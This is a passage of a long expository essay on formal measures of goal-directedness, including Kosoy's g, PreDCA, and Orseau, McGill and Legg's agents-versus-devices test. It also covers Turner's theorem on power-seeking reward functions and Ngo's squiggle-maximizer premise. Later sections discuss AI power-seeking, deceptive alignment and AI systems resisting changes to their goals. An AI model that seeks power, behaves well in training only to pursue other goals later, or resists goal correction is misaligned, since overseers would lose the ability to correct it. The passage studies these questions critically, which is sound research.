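An automaton needs n − 1 states to maximise a utility function that ranks n alternatives with no ties. It has to remember the best alternative so far, which takes one state for each alternative except the best of all, because it can stop as soon as it reads that one. A guest with a full ranking of 20 fruits therefore needs 19 states, while a guest who always takes the first fruit offered needs one.

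Salant proved that any rule simpler than this must depend on the order of the list. Suppose a guest's choice between an apple and a banana never depends on which comes first. His automaton can stop immediately on reading at most one of the two fruits, because otherwise it would choose whichever came first. Nor can it move to the same state after an apple as after a banana. If the guest prefers the apple, the automaton must choose the apple when the list is an apple and then a banana. If both fruits led to the same state, it would also choose the apple when the list was two bananas, which contains no apple. So at most one fruit can make the automaton stop immediately, and each of the others needs its own state, which makes at least n − 1 states.

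The second part of the theorem covers rules that never depend on the order of the list, however long the list is. If no ranking can explain such a rule, it needs strictly more states than maximisation does. One example is a polite guest who always takes the second-best item on offer. Another is the guest who chose in a circle, assuming he also chooses from all three fruits without regard to their order. He needs at least three states, while a guest who ranks the three fruits needs two.

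In this language Freeman is partly right, and this time there is a proof. Among rules that ignore the order of the options, those that maximise an ordinary ranking need the fewest states. But habits that use the order need even fewer, such as always taking the first-named fruit. Salant also counts only the states, and not the instructions for what to do in each one, which could make up most of a description measured in bits.

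Maximisation has a very different complexity in another limited language. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (2008) considers people who choose by going through a checklist of desirable properties. As the number of preference levels grows, the length of the shortest checklist that reproduces a person's preferences shrinks rapidly relative to that number. Twenty yes-or-no properties can distinguish 2^20 levels, a little over a million. An automaton of Salant's type would need about a million states to rank that many alternatives.

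Exact proofs in limited languages therefore depend on the choice of language, but experiments can help with that choice. *Complexity and Procedural Choice* reports a laboratory test in which the best strategy for a simple task required a moderately complex procedure. Most subjects used simpler procedures, with fewer states, which were often worse. When the computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the best and most complex procedures. The number of states therefore measured real mental effort, at least for these people and this task.

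## Definitions that compare the goal with the work of pursuing it

A prior that weights utility functions by description length can give contrived functions a lot of weight, as the bounds on copying functions showed. An observer can instead exclude contrived functions with a definition under which a utility function explains a policy only if it is much simpler than the policy. "Win at chess" would then explain a strong player's moves, but the player's copying function would not, because it is about as long as the policy it copies.

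Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, turned this idea into a measure she calls *goal-directed intelligence*, or g. She wanted to know whether an agent's behaviour alone can show that it has goals, and what they are.

### Kosoy's measure

A policy p has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find a utility function U and a set of beliefs about the environment that pass a test. Every policy q that scores at least as well as p by U, under those beliefs, must satisfy:

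K(q) ≥ K(U) + cost of the beliefs + g

The definition scores an agent's beliefs by the number of bits by which they diverge from a universal prior over environments, so the universal prior itself scores zero.

In the earlier example, the guest's plain aim takes 60 bits and his policy takes 200. Suppose that his beliefs take 30 bits and that no policy shorter than 200 bits gets him as much of what he wants. His g is then at least 200 − 60 − 30 = 110. His copying function takes 220 bits, and with the universal prior as his beliefs, which adds no bits, it gives 200 − 220 = −20.

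Copying functions give a g near zero for every policy. Only policies that act like p earn the full point, so the shortest of them is about as long as p. The copying function is also about as long as p, so the difference between the two lengths is only a constant. Because p does as well as itself, g also can't exceed K(p). A guest who always takes the first-named fruit follows a short policy, so his g is low whatever he wants.

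The measure also excludes two other troublesome explanations. Under the constant utility function, every policy does equally well, including the shortest, so g is not above zero. The same is true of the explanation that the guest hates ripe fruit and always chooses wrongly, because almost any policy would do better than his by that standard. The measure therefore excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's pair with two minus signs. But it does so by considering only goals that the agent achieves, which doesn't prove that the guest likes ripe fruit.

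### Hiding the policy in the beliefs

Someone could also try to encode the policy in the agent's beliefs. The guest might want only fruit but believe that departing from his policy would end the supply forever, like the agents with dogmatic priors. Kosoy's definition prevents this by also counting the complexity of the beliefs.

Her formula does not seem to achieve it, because it penalizes beliefs for possibilities that the agent neglects but not for those he adds. Suppose a guest follows a list of 1,000 coin tosses. He believes with probability 0.999 that departing from the list would end the supply of fruit, and otherwise he holds the universal prior. By the usual definition of divergence, the penalty for these beliefs is at most log2(1,000), or about ten bits, however long the list is. Any policy that does as well must reproduce almost the whole list, so if the wish for fruit takes 120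 bits, his g is about 1,000 − 10 − 120, or 870. Kosoy's discussion does not include this calculation, but it follows from her formula as written. Penalizing the description length of the beliefs would fix this, since the description would have to contain the list.

### Why the work must be hard

That repair seems to rule out a high g, because if a short planner can derive a policy from its utility function and beliefs, the policy can't be much longer than those two together. Kosoy noticed this problem from the start and found two ways around it.

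One is to charge for computation as well as length. In this version a program first prepares a circuit, and the circuit then chooses the acts one at a time. For a trained AI system, the preparation corresponds to training and the circuit to the finished system. There are five costs:

- the length of the program;
- the size of the circuit, which stands for the time it takes to choose an act;
- the space the circuit needs, which is its depth or the number of bits it remembers, whichever is larger;
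- the time the program takes to prepare the circuit;
- the space the program needs while preparing it.

Kosoy takes the logarithm of each of the two times, multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results. Trying every string of n bits takes about 2^n steps, and the base-2 logarithm of 2^n is n. With a weight of one, finding an n-bit answer by brute force therefore adds about as much to the total as writing the answer into the program.

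Suppose the guest's fruit is in a box with a 100-bit code. A short equation shows whether a code is right, but nobody knows a faster way to find the code than trying them all. The wish to open the box and the beliefs about it have a combined complexity of 60 bits. A policy that opens the box must either contain the code or search for it, and has a complexity of about 100 bits either way, so g is about 40. If running time didn't count towards complexity, "try every code until one fits" would be a simple policy, and g would be about zero.

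Kosoy first thought that the definition needed these limits on computation, but later realised that it also makes sense without them. The universal prior is made up of computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so no program can always work out the best policy for an agent that holds it, and policies ever closer to the best can need ever longer descriptions. Kosoy calls a policy *perfectly goal-directed* if g is infinite, meaning that no computable policy does as well. No real agent can meet this standard, because only uncomputable policies do.

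### How much g depends on the reference machine

Kosoy says that g, like description length, changes by at most a constant between reference machines. This requires the penalty for the beliefs to change by at most a constant too, which it does if the penalty is a description length. She contrasts g with an older measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity. For some reference machines, the agent that scores highest on that measure has a dogmatic prior and repeats a single act forever.

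The constant for g can still be larger than the guest's 110 bits, so those bits could disappear on another machine. Whether a policy is perfectly goal-directed doesn't depend on the machine, because adding a constant to an infinite number doesn't make it finite.

### The exchange about wrappers

One critic doubted that the measure could separate goal-directed policies from others. Every policy has a copying function, which the critic described as the policy inside a *wrapper*, a few lines of code that add very little to its length. The critic asked whether Kosoy had a way around this or was content to let so little added length separate the two kinds of policy.

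Kosoy replied that her measure rules out wrapped policies because it penalizes the complexity of the reward function. If the function is about as complex as the policy, g is about zero. An overhead of a few bits was far too large for her purposes, since the function had to be much simpler than the policy.

The critic still objected that any trick that shortens the reward function also shortens the policy, because one can recover the policy from the wrapped version. The critic concluded that the policy could never be much longer than the function. Kosoy agreed that this holds for the wrapped function, but said that other reward functions could be much shorter than the policy. Her measure depends on whether at least one such function exists.

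Both of them were right about the functions they had in mind. A strong chess player has a copying function that is consistent with every move, and the measure doesn't make it improbable, but the player's high g comes from "win at chess". Freeman's claim was about the weight of such functions, whereas Kosoy's definition gives them no credit. The definition also leaves open which real agents have a simple utility function, and this can only be learned by studying those agents.

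### The conjecture that intelligent agents have definite goals

Two very different utility functions might both account for a policy with a high g, but Kosoy conjectured that this can't happen when g is high enough. If a policy's g reaches that level under two explanations, each a utility function with its own beliefs, then the best policy according to the second should be almost as good as possible by the first. A waiter who adopted either explanation would serve the guest nearly equally well.

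Kosoy saw this as opposed to Armstrong's view that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. Someone objected that two different utility functions could have the same best policy, so the conjecture would not let anyone infer the true one. Kosoy answered that an observer who wants to help only needs to act well according to the unknown function, not to identify it. If the observed policy is already the best possible, the helper can copy it. She hoped for results about agents with limited computing power, in which a helper watches someone do as well as their resources allow and then does better on their behalf. In the same reply, she said her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work.

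She also thought it possible to prove that chance rarely produces intelligence. If a computable random procedure picks a policy, the probability that the policy's g exceeds a given level should approach zero as the level rises. Under the original penalty on beliefs, a guest who tosses coins forever would be a counterexample, because he could hold a dogma about an endless list.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 status report on Kosoy's research programme, drew a similar correction. A reader asked whether a utility function could be changed slightly, far from what the best policy does, without changing which policy is best. The reply conceded that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated, because the utility can be set to zero after an act the policy never takes. For example, suppose a guest never orders durian and is right to avoid it. Setting his utility to zero whenever he has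 ordered durian leaves the same dinner best, so his behaviour fits the changed function as well as his real one. The example refutes the conjecture that behaviour fixes the whole utility function, though a conjecture about which acts are best could still be true.

### How rarely a random policy does as well

Kosoy later used a related measure in a proposal for an AI that works out who its user is and what they want. *PreDCA*, a summary of her talk on the proposal, takes its title from the proposal's name, which stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing, decides which of them is its user, and infers that person's utility function. The weight of a utility function U is proportional to:

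2^(−K(U)) / (chance that a random policy does at least as well by U)

A function gets a high weight if it is simple and the person is unusually good at satisfying it. On a logarithmic scale, each bit in the function's description subtracts one point from its weight, and each halving of the chance of satisfying it that well adds one.

A reader of the summary asked where the random policies come from. If every sequence of acts is equally likely, the reader said, the formula will eventually conclude that a person's utility function is to act exactly as their own brain would. Some invented figures show why. Suppose a guest takes the riper of two fruits nine times in ten. A taste for ripe fruit takes 120 bits to describe. His brain determines every choice, including the mistakes, and the function "act exactly like this brain" takes 10,120 bits. The logarithms of the two weights are then:

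| Number of offers | Taste for ripe fruit | "Act exactly like this brain" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 535 − 120 = 415 | 1,000 − 10,120 = −9,120 |
| 30,000 | 15,937 − 120 = 15,817 | 30,000 − 10,120 = 19,880 |

A random policy has one chance in two of matching each of the guest's acts, so the copying function gains a full point per offer. A random policy is more likely to choose ripe fruit nine times in ten than to match every act, so the taste for ripe fruit gains only about half a point per offer. The copying function catches up after about 21,000 offers. If the guest never made a mistake, both functions would gain a point per offer and the taste for ripe fruit would keep its lead. The objection therefore applies to agents who pursue their goals imperfectly, as people do.

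Someone else agreed and argued that the problem doesn't even require a brain with a short description, because a function that simply lists the acts would gain weight without limit. On this argument, each act adds only one symbol to the list but cuts the chance of a random match by a factor of N, where N is the number of possible acts. But a symbol that picks out one of N acts takes about log2(N) bits, which cancels the gain. A plain list therefore gains no weight, and the copying function gains weight only if the brain's description is shorter than the record.

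The same commenter suggested fixing this by making simple policies more likely than complicated ones. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which contains a later version of the measure, also recommends this. If the guest's policy takes 10,100 bits, the chance that a random policy matches it is now about 2^(−10,100), however long the record grows. The copying function's score is then about 10,100 − 10,120 = −20, which is close to zero again.

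How high the taste for ripe fruit scores depends on how hard ripe fruit is to get. Telling from colour and smell which fruit is riper may be much harder than recognising ripeness after the first bite. If the shortest policy that chooses as well as the guest takes 3,000 bits, his taste scores about 3,000 − 120 = 2,880, by far the highest score. But if the riper fruit is nearly always named first, the policy "take the first-named" does as well and takes perhaps ten bits. The taste for ripe fruit then scores about −110, and the copying function scores 90 bits higher.

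The remedy therefore works only if the goal is short compared with the shortest way of achieving it. The commenter assumed this when claiming that any policy that scored higher than the person on a simple function would be too complex. The observer also can't learn from the guest's behaviour how to draw random policies. Someone has to choose a method, and that determines whether the formula returns a taste for fruit or a copy of the brain.

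*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* defines g as minus the logarithm of the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the agent's own. Unlike the original measure, this one cannot be infinite, though the paper says it should be possible to prove that agents with arbitrarily high finite values exist. The measure depends on the agent's source code as well as its behaviour, because the calculation uses the code to locate the agent in the universe. Kosoy has said elsewhere that she suspects a finite g leaves a person's utility function somewhat ambiguous, but she thought an AI could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by choosing cautiously.

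### Agents and devices

All these measures assume that the system has a utility function and rate how well the system does according to it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead compares a goal-based description of the system with one that mentions no goals. The contrast comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict a system's behavior from the laws of physics, as we do for a falling stone, or we can treat the system as if it had beliefs and desires and predict that it will act sensibly. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because we would still have to explain why it falls along a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple. For the Go program AlphaGo, the goal-based description is simpler, because "it wants to win" is short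 and the network that picks its moves consists of a huge list of numbers.

In the paper, a *device* is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* is a utility function combined with a planner that usually takes one of the best acts but errs at some unknown rate. The observer begins with a probability of one half that the system is a device and one half that it is an agent, and spreads each half over the possible devices or goals. Bayes' rule then gives:

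P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the average probability that the agents on the list assign to the observed acts, and M_device is the same average for the devices. No single goal has to be right, because the method adds up the contributions of all the goals.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can react only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 3 × 10^14 deterministic devices. Agents know the whole map and have only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters steered the triangle themselves and then calculated how well the device and agent descriptions fitted. The table gives the results converted into bits, where fewer bits mean a better fit.

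| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The results mostly agree with common sense. The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about ten bits, or odds of nearly a thousand to one. The roundabout route to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because a clumsy agent is more likely than a device that happened to reach such an awkward place. The paper's figures for the wall-following run don't quite agree with one another, but they all favour a device by more than 20 bits. For the random moves, neither description is shorter than one that treats each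 move as the roll of a four-sided die, which would take exactly 200 bits. The method still gives a device a probability of 92%, because it has to choose either an agent or a device.

The result of the switching run depends heavily on which agents are on the list. For the same moves by the triangle, the figure is 44 bits if agents may change their goals along the way and 133 bits if they keep the same goal throughout. In the second case, the device wins by 40 bits.

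The verdicts in these experiments are clear partly because the list of goals is short and sensible, with only the four balloons and no contrived functions. If the list also included a copying function for every device, weighted as the devices are, an agent that wanted to follow the rule "turn at walls" would fit the wall-following run about as well as the device that follows it. The agents' average would then rise almost to the devices' level, and the observer could no longer confidently tell an agent from a device.

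Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that includes every computable device and every computable utility function, each weighted by its description length. This version allows contrived functions again. Its universal prior over devices also includes a device that contains a planner and runs it on a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes at most the length of that planner in extra bits. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed a fixed number of bits, however long and purposeful the record is.

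To get around this limit, they suggest penalising devices for slow computation as well as length. A device that has to plan is then penalised for the time its planning takes, while an agent is not. But this favours agents too much, since everything may look like an agent if any device can be rewritten as one with a suitable goal. As a possible correction, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function, from 2^(−length) to 2^(−2 × length).

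A plain aim of 60 bits then counts as 120, and a copying function of 220 bits counts as 440. The correction adds most to copying functions because they are long, and it may well classify systems sensibly. But the paper offers the factor of two only as an example and does not derive it. A factor of three would penalise copying functions more heavily, but it would also classify more systems with fairly complicated goals as devices.

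*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) names *Agents and Devices* as its closest predecessor. The 2024 paper, by MacDermott and colleagues, adapts a method for inferring rewards from behaviour to measure how far a system can be seen as pursuing a goal. The measure can be applied to a known utility function or to a class of candidates. With a class, the observer again has to decide which functions to include. If the class contained a copying function for every policy, every policy would presumably look goal-directed.

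## Claims about two other classes of goals

Freeman's claim is about the weight that a simplicity prior gives to one class of utility functions. People who worry about the goals of future AI systems have made similar claims about other classes. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, proved a lower bound on the weight that a simplicity prior gives to goals best served by keeping one's options open. Richard Ngo argued, without proof, that the simplest goals resemble a wish to fill the universe with copies of one small pattern. Turner's theorem has the form Kennaway asked for, while Ngo's claim is closer to Freeman's informal reply.

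### A theorem about keeping options open

Suppose the waiter offers the guest either a banana or a bowl holding an apple and a cherry, from which he may take one fruit. Taking the banana ends the meal, while asking for the bowl leaves him a further choice. Turner would call asking for the bowl *power-seeking*, which in his theorem means only that an act keeps strictly more options open or leads towards a larger set of final states.

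Turner works with a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a finite set of states, the acts available in each state, and the probability that each act leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally. For a given situation, Turner compares the computable reward functions for which seeking power is strictly best with those that favour a particular act that doesn't seek power. Some functions belong to neither class. A constant function, for example, makes both acts equally good.

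The proof relies on a permutation, a rule that exchanges the rewards of some states. In the example, exchanging the rewards for the banana and the apple is enough. This table lists all the ways to give the three fruits 1, 2 and 3 points.

| Points for banana, apple, cherry | Best first act | Points after the exchange | Best first act after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Banana | 2, 3, 1 | Bowl |
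| 3, 1, 2 | Banana | 1, 3, 2 | Bowl |
| 2, 3, 1 | Bowl | 3, 2, 1 | Banana |
| 1, 3, 2 | Bowl | 3, 1, 2 | Banana |
| 2, 1, 3 | Bowl | 1, 2, 3 | Bowl |
| 1, 2, 3 | Bowl | 2, 1, 3 | Bowl |

Both functions that favour the banana turn into functions that favour the bowl. The reverse isn't true, because a guest who likes cherries best wants the bowl before and after the exchange. Turner uses the word *orbit* for the set of all functions reachable by rearranging the same rewards. He proves that in the situations his theorems cover, keeping options open is at least as good as the alternative for at least half of every orbit. In this example, keeping options open is better for four of the six functions.

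This only counts functions. A simplicity prior could still give the two functions that favour the banana more weight than the other four together, so Turner proved a separate theorem about weights. Let C be the number of bits it takes to describe the permutation and apply it to a reward function. The proof has four steps:

1. The permutation turns every function that favours the banana into one that favours the bowl.
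2. It never turns two different functions into the same one, because exchanging the rewards a second time restores the original.
3. A program for the new function needs only the program for the old one and C more bits, so the new function has at least 2^(−C) times the weight of the old one.
4. Adding up these weights gives the bound:

weight of the power-seeking functions ≥ 2^(−C) × weight of the functions that favour the other act

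This is the method described earlier for comparing two classes without sorting their members, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle to it.

If C is 100, the factor 2^(−100) is about 8 × 10^(−31), so the functions that favour the other act could have practically all of the two classes' combined weight. The theorem guarantees the power-seeking functions about a thousandth of that weight if C is 10, a third if C is 1, and only half even if C is 0. Turner explained that he couldn't prove the two weights equal because some universal machines may give especially short descriptions to functions that don't seek power. The rigged machine does this for any function its builder chooses.

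### The cost of describing the permutation

A stronger result seemed possible for a while. In a discussion of Turner's related results, a reader asked whether they would still hold under a simplicity prior instead of a uniform distribution over utility functions. Rohin Shah answered that they probably would. He claimed that for every utility function that doesn't lead to power-seeking, there are N that do, each longer by at most a small constant.

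As a hypothetical example, if N were about a million (2^20) and the constant were 10 bits, the N power-seeking functions together would have 2^20 × 2^(−10) = 1,024 times the weight of the original function. If this held for every such original function, and the new functions were all different, power-seeking would dominate.

A critic replied that a program for one of the N functions has to specify which permutation it applies. Specifying one of 2^20 permutations takes about 20 bits, so each new program is 30 bits longer than the original, not 10, and together the new functions have 2^20 × 2^(−30), or about a thousandth, of the original's weight. Adding more permutations doesn't help, because each then takes more bits to specify. Shah agreed that he had left out these bits. He still thought the conclusion would be similar, with power-seeking at worst slightly less probable than the alternative.

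The critic then questioned the constant itself. Turner's proof finds a suitable permutation by testing every permutation of the states. The program that does this has to contain a description of the environment, since the test depends on which acts lead where. According to the critic, this would take far more than 100 bits even for a very simple environment, so the proof's lower bound on the weight of the constructed functions would be less than 2^(−100) times the weight of the originals. Their actual weight might be higher, but the proof didn't show that. Shah then retracted his original claim.

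Turner had made a related mistake. The first version of his post claimed that C was the same for every environment, but the proof treated the environment as an input to the search program without counting the environment's complexity. He later added a correction and pointed out that, by the same reasoning, any string would be simple, because a program that copies its input can output any string it is given. His bound is therefore weaker in more complex environments.

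Whether the environment's description should count depends on what the prior is for. If an observer already knows the environment and lets every program consult a description of it, the search needs only a short fixed instruction, and C is small in every environment. If the observer has to describe the environment too, C grows with that description. The same issue arose with the guest's planner.

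### Turner's reply that the bound is loose

Turner thought that the power-seeking functions might well have far more weight than his bound guarantees, and may have a significant share of the total. The proof counts only the power-seeking functions obtained by permuting others, and leaves out all other ways of writing such functions. It also uses a single permutation where many would work, and he thought it implausible that all of them would need long descriptions. Finally, it assumes nothing about how many more options the power-seeking act offers.

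The critic's first objection applies to his point about the number of permutations. The weights 2^(−K) of all the permutations add up to at most 1, so summing their contributions cannot raise the guaranteed ratio above 1.

His point about other ways of writing power-seeking functions is stronger, and a simple example confirms it. Seeking power is strictly best under a reward function that gives 1 to a single state the agent can reach only by keeping its options open, and 0 to every other state. In an environment with a million numbered states, it takes 20 to 30 bits to name one of them. If the rest of the program brings the total to 50 bits, this function alone has a weight of 2^(−50), about 10^15 times what the theorem guarantees when C is 100. The bound is therefore very loose in such cases, but the example doesn't show that power-seeking functions have most of the weight.

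Turner also defended the general conclusion in his discussion with Shah, which was about utility functions over whole histories. He argued that a fairly short function can assign 1 if the agent takes a certain action at a certain time after a certain history, and 0 otherwise. Such a function can be written for any action and time, so in his view a simplicity prior would change the quantities but not the general conclusion. These functions resemble Freeman's example of a preference for sneezing at 3:15:03pm. Like tables, they are short only if the history they include has a short description.

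### Conditions on the environment

The permutation exists only if the environment has the right kind of symmetry. Shah, who also summarised Turner's results for a newsletter, compared a local shop that sells books and video games with a supermarket that sells food, plants, cleaning supplies and tools. The local shop matches part of the supermarket if we pair books with food and video games with plants. Any reward function that leads a shopper to the local shop for books then has a counterpart that leads the shopper to the supermarket for food. Shah cautioned that we may know that the shopper loves books and cares little for food, and that people still debate whether good models of the real world contain such symmetries.

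Another critic complained that Turner's paper gave no simple description of the environments its main claim covers. One of the critic's examples was a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. Suppose turning left means immediate death, which always leads to the same final state, and turning right continues the game. After turning right, no strategy can guarantee any particular final state, because the state includes the ghost's random position. The futures on the left then have no exact match among the futures on the right, so the proof doesn't apply.

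The same critic described a car on a one-way street with five places to stop. The car can stay or move forward, but not back. At the first place, staying keeps the most options open. But if a reward function has one best place, that place is further along in four cases out of five, so the best act is to move on. Turner replied that the example supported his theory, because in four cases out of five the best place is one of the first four, so the car avoids the last place, which it could never leave. They disagreed partly about whether a theory of power-seeking should describe the agent's next act or the place where it ends up.

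### What Turner no longer endorses

In May 2023, Turner added a note saying that the post's narrow technical claims were correct but that it was practically irrelevant to AI alignment. In a 2024 note, he said he no longer endorsed the post because its speculation seemed wrong. His example was deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. The post had suggested that his symmetry arguments might help explain why this behaviour is prevalent, but nobody knows that it is.

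He objected mainly to treating reward functions as goals. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how strongly each experience changes the neural network. The trained network need not represent that reward or have it as a goal. Trained policies are also usually not optimal. So even if we knew exactly how much weight a simplicity prior gives to power-seeking reward functions, we would still not know how likely a trained system is to seek power.

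In later work, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal behaviour. They study decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from their environment. Many are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli find that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how such theorems bear on the risk from AI. He describes the underlying claim as being that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals and will therefore pursue it. Turner's theorem about simplicity addresses only part of this claim. It concerns the weight of reward functions that favour certain acts, and it assumes that the agent will act on whichever function it has.

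### The premise about filling the universe

Ngo's claim is a premise in an argument that highly intelligent AI systems could end up with goals that nobody intended. He considers a "squiggle-maximizer", an AI that tries to fill the universe with a tiny pattern that means nothing to people, such as molecules of a certain shape. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. Ngo was reconstructing Yudkowsky's ideas in his own terms, and didn't claim that either of them would endorse the argument.

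Ngo's argument begins with the claim that an intelligent system finds patterns in what it observes and can then store the patterns instead of every detail. For example, someone who recognises a cat in a photograph can remember the cat and a few particulars without remembering every pixel. Ngo infers that strong forces will compress the representations of AI systems as they become more intelligent. He assumes this will affect their representations of goals too, and asks which goals are simplest to represent.

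He suggests that these goals are *decomposable* and broad in scope. A goal is decomposable if the value of the whole is the sum of the values of separate parts, so the goal doesn't have to specify how the parts interact. "As many squiggles as possible" is decomposable because each squiggle counts the same whatever the others are like. A goal with narrower scope, such as "as many squiggles as possible in this room", needs a definition of a room, which has many borderline cases. A limit that comes from physics, such as the part of the universe that light from here could ever reach, is easier to state precisely.

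An earlier version of Ngo's post proposed goals with no limit. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate the constraints of rationality. Ngo took this as a sign that such goals have hidden complexity, and changed his claim to be about goals with broad scope. He called arguments about the simplicity of goals vague and speculative, and wanted only to show that his conclusion was plausible.

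He also compared squiggle-maximisation with *utilitarianism*, the moral theory that we should maximise total welfare. Some utilitarians define welfare as a list of many goods, others as satisfied preferences, and others as pleasure alone. The last version is the simplest and discards the most of what people ordinarily value. Some of its extreme supporters talk of filling the universe with matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. A commenter doubted that these philosophers live by their theory, since they may still enjoy complex music and raise families. Ngo replied that he found it striking that they cared about the idea at all.

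The copying utility functions discussed earlier are a problem for this premise. A function could give one point for every step at which the agent does nothing. This function is decomposable because the points add up, and it has no limits in time or space. On a machine that reads histories of acts, it takes about a line to describe, while the description of a function that counts squiggles must specify their shape and how to recognise it. Decomposability and broad scope therefore don't by themselves lead to goals about the physical world. Ngo's premise also needs the assumption that the agent's goals are about the state of the world and not its own acts.

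A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, gave a different reason for expecting tiny patterns. Many utility functions give a point for each object of a certain kind, and an agent that wants as many points as possible will make each object as small as it can be and still count. This reason concerns how best to satisfy a function, not how long its description is, so it could also apply to a complicated function. When asked for a number, he estimated that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, but thought this could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if their goals turned out to be far more complicated than human ones.

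### Whether compression makes a goal simple

One commenter objected to Ngo's argument on the grounds that a compressed representation doesn't make the goal built on it simple. In the commenter's account, an agent first turns its observations into features, such as "there is a dog here", and then assigns a value to the features. The goal as a function of the world includes both steps. The representation is compressed if a few features are enough to describe each scene, but the rule that recognises a dog in any picture may need a huge number of parameters.

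For example, the taste for ripe fruit, written as "one point for each ripe piece", might take 20 bits if a test for ripeness is already available. If the test takes a million bits, the complete function takes about 1,000,020, unless there is a shorter way to write it. A more intelligent guest might have a better test, but it could be longer.

Ngo answered that by a simple goal he meant one with a highly compressed representation. He said the representation of a dog should include everything needed to use the concept, such as fur, a mouth and a nose, because otherwise every concept that a network stored in a single neuron would be equally simple. But the commenter pointed out that this makes the concept of a dog look complicated, even though forming it takes intelligence and is supposed to be an example of compression.

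Another critic argued that a goal may only look shorter because the agent has learned more concepts. Suppose an AI must choose a number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. It then learns the concept of an even number and can describe the same goal as "choose an even number". The description is shorter, but the AI will accept the same numbers.

In the terms used for utility functions, the AI has changed its reference machine. Describing a set of numbers from 1 to 10 takes ten bits if we answer yes or no for each number. In a language with one-word names for sixteen common sets, including "even", naming the even numbers takes only four bits. The function hasn't changed, so its shorter description isn't evidence that the goal has become simpler.

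Ngo replied that people often can't keep a goal intact when their concepts change. His example was someone who believes the Earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. This goal is extremely complicated in modern terms, because defining the edge requires imagining a world with different physics and a vast conspiracy to fake the photographs from space. Ngo expected the person to adopt a simpler goal, such as going into space, reaching one of the poles or exploring new frontiers. He made a similar argument about a goal that involves air. People once thought of air as a basic substance, but it is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. Someone who wanted to keep the old goal would have to decide which other mixtures, temperatures and pressures still count as air, and might find it simpler to care about gases in general.

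The critic accepted that several old goals might turn into the same new one but, unlike Ngo, still expected the new goal to correspond closely to the old one in most cases. Ngo's reply answers the example of the even numbers only by making a different claim. An agent that stops trying to reach the edge of the Earth and pursues space travel instead has changed what it wants, so the new goal isn't just a shorter description of the old one. No theorem about description length can settle whether minds tend to change their goals in this way, or how far they go.

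Other commenters doubted that intelligence is associated with simple goals. One pointed out that intelligent animals represent things that less intelligent ones don't. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a person's more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao's goals include proving theorems that most people can't understand. The critic who gave the example of even numbers added that growing wiser had made them appreciate more complexity in what they cared about.

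### Ngo's follow-up

In a follow-up post, Ngo weakened the premise about compression. He noted that a mind needs quick access to facts as well as short representations. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution could forget many facts about animals and work them out again, but it is more useful to remember them. The theory may increase how much the ranger has to store, but it organises the facts and helps the ranger predict how new animals will behave. Ngo therefore replaced compression with *systematicity*, the extent to which a mind arranges its representations in a hierarchy, with simple ones at the top that could be used to work out those below. He thought that intelligence puts pressure on minds to become more systematic, but admitted that nobody could yet justify this rigorously.

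He also considered the objection that this pressure might affect beliefs more than goals, because beliefs have to match reality and goals don't. He replied that there is no sharp line between the two. Wanting something as a means to an end, for example, is much like believing it would help achieve that end. He added that an agent with many conflicting goals would struggle to act coherently, and would have to judge new cases that didn't fit its old categories. If it judged them one by one, its concepts would become very complicated, so it would do better to look for principles that covered them all.

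Ngo was less sure that the process would continue until only the simplest goals were left. People might prevent it by how they design and train AI systems. The systems might also resist it, since changing an agent's goal usually makes it less likely to achieve its current one. He found this second possibility compelling enough to suggest treating goal preservation as a requirement of ideal agents, as important as simplicity. If that is right, an agent's goals depend on its history as well as on their description length, and the universal prior would be a poor guide to them.

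### What each claim defines, proves and assumes

| | Turner's theorem | Ngo's premise |
|---|---|---|
| Class of goals | Computable reward functions for which seeking power is strictly best in a given situation | Goals that resemble "as many copies of one small pattern as possible" |
| Measure of simplicity | Description length on a chosen universal machine | Length of the representation in an intelligent agent's own concepts |
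| Claim | The class has at least 2^(−C) times the weight of the functions that favour another act | The simplest goals belong to the class |
| Support | A proof | An informal argument and a comparison with utilitarianism |
| Main assumptions | A finite environment with the right symmetry, which the agent observes fully and in which it acts optimally | Representations of goals become shorter as beliefs do, and the goals are about the world |

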